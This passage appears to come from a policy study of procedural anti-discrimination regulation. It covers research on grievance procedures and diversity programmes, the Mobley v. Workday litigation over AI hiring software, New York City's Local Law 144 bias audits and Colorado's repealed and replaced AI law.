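Grievance procedures fit this account well. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) showed that personnel journals were recommending them as protection against lawsuits when judges still gave them little weight. Courts later came to accept them as a defense.

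Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, looked for the same pattern in a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges mentioning an employer's structures, treating them as relevant to whether it had discriminated, and deferring to them, that is, inferring that the employer had treated people fairly without examining whether the structures worked. Deference grew more common over the period, and judges deferred more readily when the employee was in a weak position. The sample ends a year after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so most of the change happened before the Supreme Court required anything of the kind.

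The study shows that judges changed how they reasoned, but not that they reached more wrong results. Most disputes settle without an opinion, and the cases that reached judges in the 1990s differed from those of the 1960s, when many employers had only just stopped excluding Black workers openly. Some grievance procedures may also have deserved the credit judges gave them. The stronger criticism is that a judge who doesn't ask how many complaints a procedure upheld, or what happened to the people who made them, cannot tell a good procedure from a bad one.

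In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman argues that data protection is going the same way. Recent privacy laws are broadly worded and rely on impact assessments, privacy officers, records and consent forms. Companies leave their interpretation to compliance staff and vendors of compliance software, who tend to treat the law as a risk to the company and build tools that generate records. Waldman fears that regulators and courts will come to accept those records as privacy protection.

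Facebook, for example, had to have its privacy programme assessed by an outside firm every two years under a 2012 settlement. PricewaterhouseCoopers found Facebook's controls effective for the two years to February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that a researcher had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Waldman's argument is still more of a forecast than Edelman's, since he has no comparable series of court opinions. European data protection authorities have also fined companies for what they did with data, regardless of how good their records were.

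### Which measures changed who became a manager?

Edelman's work does not establish whether the structures helped workers. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They surveyed 708 private workplaces about when each had adopted various equality measures, and matched the answers to the workplaces' annual reports to the EEOC from 1971 to 2002. They then compared changes in the mix of managers at workplaces that had adopted a measure with changes at those that had not.

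Measures that made someone responsible for results did the most to diversify management. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%, a Black woman by 27%, and a Black man by 12%. A rise in the odds produces a smaller percentage rise in the share of managers. For example, if 20% of managers were white women beforehand, a 19% rise in the odds would take their share to about 23%. Appointing diversity staff and writing affirmative action plans also helped, though generally by less.

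Training meant to reduce managers' biases did little, and the odds for Black women fell by about 7% afterward. Performance reviews that scored managers on diversity did no better overall. Networking and mentoring schemes had middling results. Several of the weaker measures worked better in workplaces that also had a committee, staff or plan.

The results agree with RAND's finding that injuries in California's factories fell after inspectors looked beyond the written programme to what the employer did. A committee that meets every quarter to ask why all the new managers are white men is also a procedure, but its members have to explain an outcome, whereas training is complete once everybody has attended.

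The study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly has weaknesses. Employers chose their own measures, and one that set up a committee may have had a chief executive who had just decided to take diversity seriously. The study controlled for fixed differences between workplaces, but its data don't capture every such change in attitude. It also relied on managers' memories of when each measure began. Greater diversity among managers doesn't prove that discrimination fell, although it is hard to think of a better indicator that covers three decades.

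Dobbin and Kalev used the same approach for harassment in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), with data from 805 companies over 32 years. They had no reliable count of harassment, because a good complaints procedure can raise the number of reports. They reasoned that women who are harassed often leave, so a programme that works should be followed by an increase in women managers.

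Grievance procedures, which the Supreme Court had encouraged, were followed by decreases in women's share of management jobs. So was training for ordinary employees, which typically lists forbidden behaviour and, in Dobbin and Kalev's view, treats the men in the room as suspects. Training managers to notice trouble and step in was followed by increases. The effects also varied between groups of women and with how many women were already in management.

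The measure is indirect, and women managers are a small part of the workforce. Companies may also adopt a grievance procedure just after a scandal, when women are already leaving, which would make the procedure look less effective than it is. Still, the Court had no evidence in 1998 that the procedures worked, and the best evidence since then suggests that many do not. Employers keep them partly because they help establish the defence.

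### Federal contractors and compliance reviews

Under Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, larger federal contractors also had to write an affirmative action plan. A contractor compared the share of women and minorities in each group of jobs with their share of the qualified people available, and set goals where it fell short. It had to make good-faith efforts to reach those goals, but missing one was not a breach. The Labor Department reviewed a small proportion of contractors each year and could bar a firm from federal contracts, though it rarely did.

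This was a management-based rule that included an outcome measure, and its effects are easier to study than most because some firms were contractors and others weren't. Fidan Ana Kurtulus, in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (2016), followed more than 100,000 large firms from 1973 to 2003. Black and Native American workers' share of employment grew more at contractors than at other firms, and the gains were greatest before the Reagan administration relaxed enforcement in the 1980s. Kurtulus compared each firm with itself over time, but a firm may win contracts because it is growing, and a growing firm has more vacancies through which its workforce can change.

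Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) gets closer to identifying the cause by comparing workplaces in the years around their first federal contract, and again around the point when they stopped being contractors. Five years after the rules first applied to a workplace, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or eight people in a workforce of 1,000. Surprisingly, the share kept rising at about the same pace after the duty ended.

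Miller attributes this partly to better screening. An employer that has to find more Black candidates, and doesn't want to lower its standards, has a reason to invest in better ways of judging applicants, and it keeps those methods when the duty ends. Another possible explanation is that new Black employees recommended people they knew. If Miller is right, the firms had been overlooking good candidates until the duty led them to improve their screening. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same mechanism, in which planning uncovers improvements worth keeping even without a penalty.

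The plans' effect without outside checks is less certain. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, another 2006 study by Kalev and Dobbin, compared government compliance reviews with discrimination lawsuits. Both were followed by more women and Black people in management, but the effect of reviews was stronger and lasted longer. Kalev and Dobbin attribute this to reviewers making firms change their routines, whereas a lawsuit punishes a firm for one case. The government did not choose firms for review at random, so some of the difference may reflect which firms it chose. Workplaces also reported their own figures, and an employer expecting a review has some reason to reclassify a clerical job as a managerial one.

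### The federal retreat since 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025, which ended the duty to write these plans for race and sex. Miller's result may be a poor guide to what happens next. The firms he studied kept improving after the duty ended, but they left the scheme one at a time, while the government still enforced it against their competitors. In 2025, the duty ended for everybody at once, and Trump's order also told agencies to act against diversity programmes that they considered illegal.

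Three months later, an executive order of 23 April directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission* reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan now gives priority to deliberate discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission, which had brought cases over biased software, gave up the theory in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

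On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The Justice Department argued that the guidelines expose employers to liability for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so push them to hire by race. That pressure is real. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out an exam because it feared a lawsuit. The argument is weaker against the statute than against the four-fifths rule, because Title VII lets an employer keep any practice it can show is necessary for the job. An employer that hires by race to avoid justifying its test is breaking the law.

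Title VII has not changed, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. Testing a tool for bias could look like unlawful attention to race, but skipping the test leaves employers exposed to private lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing. Former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

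The EEOC will probably withdraw the 1978 guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency has sent its proposal to the White House for review, and the agency's agenda listed a final rule for November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC does not intend the withdrawal to change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Courts could also keep using the four-fifths rule of thumb, just as they use significance tests that no agency prescribed.

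The EEOC has withdrawn its 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which gave employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if they followed set steps. An employer that analysed its workforce, found an adverse impact and adopted a plan to correct it could rely on the guidelines in good faith if accused of discrimination. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that this protection is no longer available. Employers that built programmes around the guidelines now have to defend those programmes on their merits.

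In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual workforce reports that private employers with 100 or more staff must file, along with the related record-keeping (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*). Kalev, Dobbin, Kurtulus and Miller all used these reports in their studies. Without them, researchers could not repeat the studies for the years in which employers adopted AI, or measure the effects of ending contractors' plans.

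### Does the software vendor answer for the result?

As the EEOC withdraws, private lawsuits are now the main check on unequal results. The agency filed about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026 (Littler, 2026), in an economy with millions of employers. The most important private case for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for northern California.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so repeats their biases, much as the hypothetical ranking tool does. Workday denies this and says that its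 tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

Title VII applies to employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the screening out of applicants to it. The EEOC, which had not yet changed its policy, supported this argument. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. Otherwise, an employer could blame software it doesn't understand, while the vendor could say it never hired anybody. Judge Lin rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, so the surviving federal claims rest on disparate impact.

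If courts accept the theory that a vendor acts as the employer's agent, a rejected applicant will be able to sue the vendor over the result, a right the EU's AI Act does not give her.

In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday replied that the federal law on age discrimination lets only employees, not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, a view two federal appeal courts had taken, as HR Dive reported. Judge Lin disagreed and in July 2026 refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings were about whether the alleged conduct, if proven, would break the law. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (2026), summed up one much-discussed order from March as "not much, carry on". No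 court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages anyone.

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring race, sex, age and disability claims for nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says in its filings that the three features at issue came from two companies and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored or ranked most of the 15,000 people who joined. Rejection or silence was the usual outcome both at the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and at the nearly 500 that had not.

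A comparison of 15,000 people who were nearly all rejected cannot show whether the features rejected older people more often, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. Showing that the features rejected older people more often would require the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features.

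According to Workday, nobody can calculate those rates from the evidence in the case. The data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, but not by age. Chien and colleagues, who studied 15 legal actions over biased algorithms, list missing information about protected groups among the main obstacles. An expert could estimate ages from graduation dates or work histories, with some error. But a claim that needs an impact ratio is hard to win against a company that had no duty to record the necessary figures, and such a duty would be procedural.

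Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the groups, applicants could still continue individually, but each would need the same expensive statistics to pursue a claim worth little more than some lost pay.

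## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires some employers to calculate and publish the kind of figures that the applicants suing Workday lack, though by sex and race, not by age. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the city's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. The city passed it in late 2021, delayed it twice while the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules, and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023.

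### What an employer must do

The law covers any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to substantially assist or replace a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that the tool will assess them. These duties apply even if the employer rents the tool from a vendor, as most employers do, because the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software firms based elsewhere.

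The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor reports impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. The law doesn't require them for age or disability.

Using the median can make a gap look smaller than it is. If the scores of the supermarket's 500 male and 500 female applicants follow normal curves with the same spread, about 297 men and 203 women score above the median. The audit ratio would be 0.68, although the interview ratio is 0.43. If the tool had instead led to interviews for 60 men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67, the audit ratio would be about 0.83.

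Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, according to DCWP's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to request another selection process. But Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree. An applicant who distrusts the tool may therefore be able to avoid it only by not applying.

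The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law's text doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which assumes one violation a day at the top rate. Applicants have no right to sue under the law, so only the city can enforce it.

### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix a tool that has a low ratio. The supermarket could publish its ratio of 0.68, notify its applicants and keep using the tool, then publish 0.68 again the next year. It would violate Local Law 144 only if it used the tool without the audit, the summary or the notices.

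The city's lawmakers relied on publicity to discourage biased tools. In Wright and colleagues' reconstruction of the reasoning, job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers and vendors a reason to choose fairer ones. That depends on applicants finding the audit, understanding it and being able to afford to pass up a job. Applicants also can't compare a tool's bias with that of an employer's human recruiters, since no law requires employers to publish the latter.

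Other discrimination laws still apply, and they give employers a reason to avoid publishing. Any rejected woman who wants to sue the supermarket under Title VII can use the 0.68 ratio on its website as evidence, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the cost of looking for a problem includes the lawsuits the findings might provoke, which can cost far more than $547,500. Wright and colleagues describe the likely result as deliberate ignorance.

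### Null compliance

Late in 2023, five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about automated tools from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some of the 391 may not have used such a tool, or may have judged that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent notices by email, posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or been waiting for an auditor. Others may not have known about the law, or may have chosen not to publish their results after seeing them. Some of these employers broke the law and others didn't, but a missing audit is not evidence of a breach because outsiders don't know whether the law applied to the employer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

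The problem comes from the department's definition of "substantially assist or replace". A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Because all three conditions depend on how the employer makes decisions, the law could cover only one of two employers using the same software.

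If the supermarket gives equal weight to the tool's score and to whether an applicant can work weekends, the score does not outweigh every other criterion, so on a plain reading the law does not cover the tool. But if nearly every applicant can work weekends, the score decides who gets an interview. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that the law also excludes tools that scan stored résumés or invite people to apply. People the software never invites also lose a chance at a job.

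Unlike a provider that claims an exemption from the EU's high-risk rules, a New York employer that decides it is exempt files nothing, and there is no formal way to challenge its decision.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results. The department keeps no central list of audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

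The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Null compliance makes this gap hard to interpret too, because not all such software counts as a decision tool and some companies may not hire in New York.

Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. In their own larger sample, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because an audit contains many ratios. Seven racial categories and two sexes can produce 14 combined groups, and chance will push the ratios for some of the smaller groups below 0.8 even if the tool is fair. None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women.

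The 96% figure is poor evidence that hiring tools are fair, because employers with bad results had the most reason to withhold those results or to decide that the law did not cover them.

An audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, so the result could not reveal any bias in the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of the vendor HireVue's tools, and these audits seemed to share some underlying results. Pooling is lawful, but readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer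 that posted the audit.

In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for. In more than half, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the law requires.

One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but did not publish how many applicants were in each group. One auditor judged that tools met its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

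### How missing data can move the ratio

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and many don't. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 job applicants, of whom 400 are men, 400 are women and 200 don't state their sex. It advances 200 of the men (50%) and 168 of the women (42%). The published ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, above the 0.8 mark. The table shows how the ratio would change if the auditor knew the sex of the other 200.

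| Who the 200 unknown applicants were | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the audit leaves them out | 168 of 400 (42%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.84 |
| 100 men, of whom 50 advanced; 100 women, of whom 30 advanced | 198 of 500 (39.6%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.79 |
| 100 men, of whom 50 advanced; 100 women, none of whom advanced | 168 of 500 (33.6%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.67 |
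| 200 women, none of whom advanced | 168 of 600 (28%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.56 |

In the second row, the ratio falls below 0.8 even if the tool treats women who did not state their sex only somewhat worse than women who did.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated the extremes for the published audits. If *n* is the number of known applicants in a group, *s* the number of them selected and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, as in the last row of the table. The upper limit also assumes they all belonged to this group, but that the tool selected them all, which would give a ratio of 1.23 in the example.

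Under these assumptions, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed instead that missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. That figure counts possible cases, so it does not mean that 28% of the ratios involve a violation. Still, when many applicants are missing, a published ratio of 0.84 is weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8. An employer could shrink the range by asking rejected applicants again, in confidence, for the missing information, but it has no legal incentive to do so.

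### How the city enforced the law

The department responsible for Local Law 144 mostly deals with consumer complaints and workers' pay and schedules. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

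In a December 2025 report on the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, Hoodline (2026) reported. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

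Better call handling would help, but complaints would still be a poor way to enforce this law. Applicants are the people most likely to complain, but when an employer breaks the notice rule, they don't know that software assessed them.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer posted the results. Nobody has tested these in a hearing, but the Comptroller's count is more credible because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

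The 32 companies came from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published audits. The department therefore checked only companies that had done at least part of what the law required. It did not examine those that had published nothing, where the more serious breaches are likely to be.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have asked large employers which tools they used and how much weight they gave the scores, which would have resolved much of the null compliance.

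The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look for breaches that no one had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample. Their firm would profit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

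### What changed in 2026

Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division that can handle data-based investigations. The paper advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, but it mainly describes work on pricing, subscriptions and other consumer issues.

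Commissioner Levine doesn't seem to believe in laws like Local Law 144, which he inherited. In April remarks on personalised prices and wages, he rejected "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" as a remedy for unequal power (*Remarks as Prepared*). He preferred clear limits, such as the city's minimum pay rate for delivery workers, which applies whatever an algorithm decides. His department recovered nearly $5 million in one day from Uber and two other delivery apps that had underpaid their workers. An inspector can compare a worker's pay with the legal minimum, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio.

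The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. That could include Local Law 144, and the 17 potential violations the Comptroller identified would be an obvious place to start. But no fine under the law appears to have been made public. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare and that the department had not checked whether employers corrected their mistakes.

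A City Council bill that Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight within the department, with its own online complaint portal (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026)). The Council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees, through Local Law 25 (*Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026*). Neither measure would set a minimum ratio for hiring tools.

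### Has the law reduced discrimination?

Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but credit it with making some information about hiring tools public and creating a market for auditing them. Without the published audits, nobody could have shown that auditors were using random numbers or ignoring thousands of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, which would already know how to calculate the ratios if lawmakers ever set a limit on them.

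Some weaknesses in the audit trade would remain even with better data. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the result, but the employer chooses and hires it, just as medical device makers choose their notified bodies. Auditors told other researchers that they struggled to get data, and some feared that dishonest firms would exploit the law's vagueness to pick favourable figures.

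A vendor that expected its ratio to be published might have tested its tool early and fixed any gap before the first audit. If many vendors did this, the law reduced discrimination in a way that published audits would not show. The law may also have led some employers to replace a mediocre tool with a more biased recruiter, since the law does not require audits of human decisions. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

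The audits cannot settle the question. Employers published no comparable figures before July 2023, so there is no baseline. Comparing later years is also difficult, because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and many did not identify the version of the tool. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a successor for 2024. A ratio might rise because the tool became fairer, the applicants changed or the data were pooled differently.

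A convincing study would need to compare employers in the city with employers elsewhere. Researchers could send matched fictitious applications to similar jobs in both places, but they would have had to start before the law took effect to measure the change. They could also use the annual reports that large employers file with the EEOC to compare workforces in and around the city over time.

The EEOC's plan to end those reports would also affect the audits, because auditors must use the race and sex categories on the federal form. If the form disappears, the city may need to define the categories itself, or employers could argue over which groups they must still count.

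## Colorado's repealed duty of care

New York City makes employers publish how their hiring software treats different groups but does not require them to fix any gap. Colorado's legislature went further in 2024 by creating a general duty to protect people from discriminatory AI in hiring and other important decisions, but repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027, gives people rights to notice, explanation and review.

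### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed an AI system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected a person's access to jobs, education, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Any AI recommendation that an employer used as a basis for its decision counted as a substantial factor. The supermarket with the ranking tool could not have avoided coverage by giving weekend availability as much weight as the ranking, as it might in New York.

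Providers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait such as sex, race, age or disability. Existing discrimination law, including the employer's defence that a practice is necessary for the job, therefore set the limit on harm. A supermarket that thought it could justify its impact ratio of 0.43 could have concluded that no algorithmic discrimination had occurred. Its case would have been weak if the attorney general disagreed, because the tool predicts scores given by managers who had marked women down.

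Most of the other duties were procedural. The supermarket had to run a risk management programme and assess the tool's impact every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to analyse foreseeable discrimination and describe what the supermarket had done about it. If the supermarket discovered that the tool had discriminated, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. The provider had the same reporting duty and had to give its customers documents explaining how it had tested for bias. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not need a programme or an assessment of their own.

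### Procedure as a safe harbour

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. When it sued, the court had to presume that a firm had used reasonable care if the firm had complied with the other duties in its section of the law. The attorney general could rebut the presumption, for example with an assessment in which the supermarket had recorded the gap and done nothing about it. Without such evidence, a firm that had completed the paperwork would probably have won.

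The presumption might have been harder to obtain than it appears, because the supermarket also had to review the tool each year "to ensure" that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. Read strictly, this meant that a supermarket whose tool still discriminated after the review had not complied and so lost the presumption, though a lenient reading would require only that it hold the review. Because the duty was repealed, no court will decide which reading was correct.

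A separate defence protected firms that discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and cured it. The firm also had to be otherwise in compliance with a recognised risk management framework. The law named two documents that together met this condition: the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The firm had to prove that it met these conditions.

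Neither document sets a limit on bias. NIST's framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Auditors certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 by examining their management systems, much as TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's. Following the frameworks would therefore have done little by itself for the rejected women. The requirement to cure the violation would have helped them more, because a firm that had good procedures but left a violation uncorrected had no defence. But the law did not define a cure, so the provider might have retrained the tool and claimed to have cured the violation without reconsidering the women it had already rejected.

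The argument for such a safe harbour, in Coglianese and Lazer's terms, is that protecting a firm that finds and fixes a fault raises its expected payoff from looking for one. Colorado also limited the presumption and the defence to cases brought by the attorney general. Neither would have applied if a rejected applicant had sued under ordinary discrimination law, and the applicant could have asked the court to order the supermarket to hand over its assessments.

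Some other states protect firms more. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business whose data security programme follows a recognised framework has a defence against certain claims by victims of a data breach. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans AI developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. A firm that finds a violation through its own testing or review also has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance. The provider of the ranking tool would not need this defence in Texas, because it never intended to disadvantage women.

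### Repeal before the start date

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations. He wrote to legislators that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent. Title VII has also covered unintended results since *Griggs*, but unlike the Colorado law, it does not require employers to search for them in advance.

In Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, policy analyst Grace Gedye supported the bill and valued its rights to an explanation, correction and appeal, but said the state would need to enforce the law aggressively "to deter bad faith interpretations". Business groups objected that the duties were vague and expensive. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and attempts to amend it failed, according to National Law Review's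 *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

In December 2025, President Trump joined the opposition with an executive order against state AI laws. He singled out Colorado's, saying it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal impacts. This objection has some force when a tool measures ability accurately and still produces a gap between groups, because a cautious firm might distort the tool to avoid an investigation. But the law prohibited only unlawful impacts, and an employer could justify an accurate test. The objection is weaker for the ranking tool, whose scores are already false because it underrates capable women.

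xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. On 27 April 2026, the court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser had also confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer while the replacement was pending.

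By then, a working group appointed by Polis had drafted a different law, which DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes as a shift from governance duties like those in the EU's AI Act to the disclosure model of state privacy laws. On 14 May, 17 days after the court order, Polis signed a replacement that followed the disclosure model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's case was still pending and could delay the new law too. The court had not finally decided whether a state may impose such a duty of care.

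### What the new law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the high-risk label. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, for example by ranking people. The earlier law would have set different requirements for a ranking tool.

| Subject | 2024 law, never applied | 2026 law, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding discrimination | Provider and supermarket use reasonable care | No new duty; ordinary discrimination law applies |
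| Looking for bias | Supermarket assesses the tool every year | No duty |
| Reporting bias | Both firms tell the attorney general within 90 days | No duty |
| Notice beforehand | Normally given directly to each applicant | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explaining a rejection | Main reasons, the tool's contribution, types and sources of data | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days; details of the tool and data on request |
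| Correcting data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
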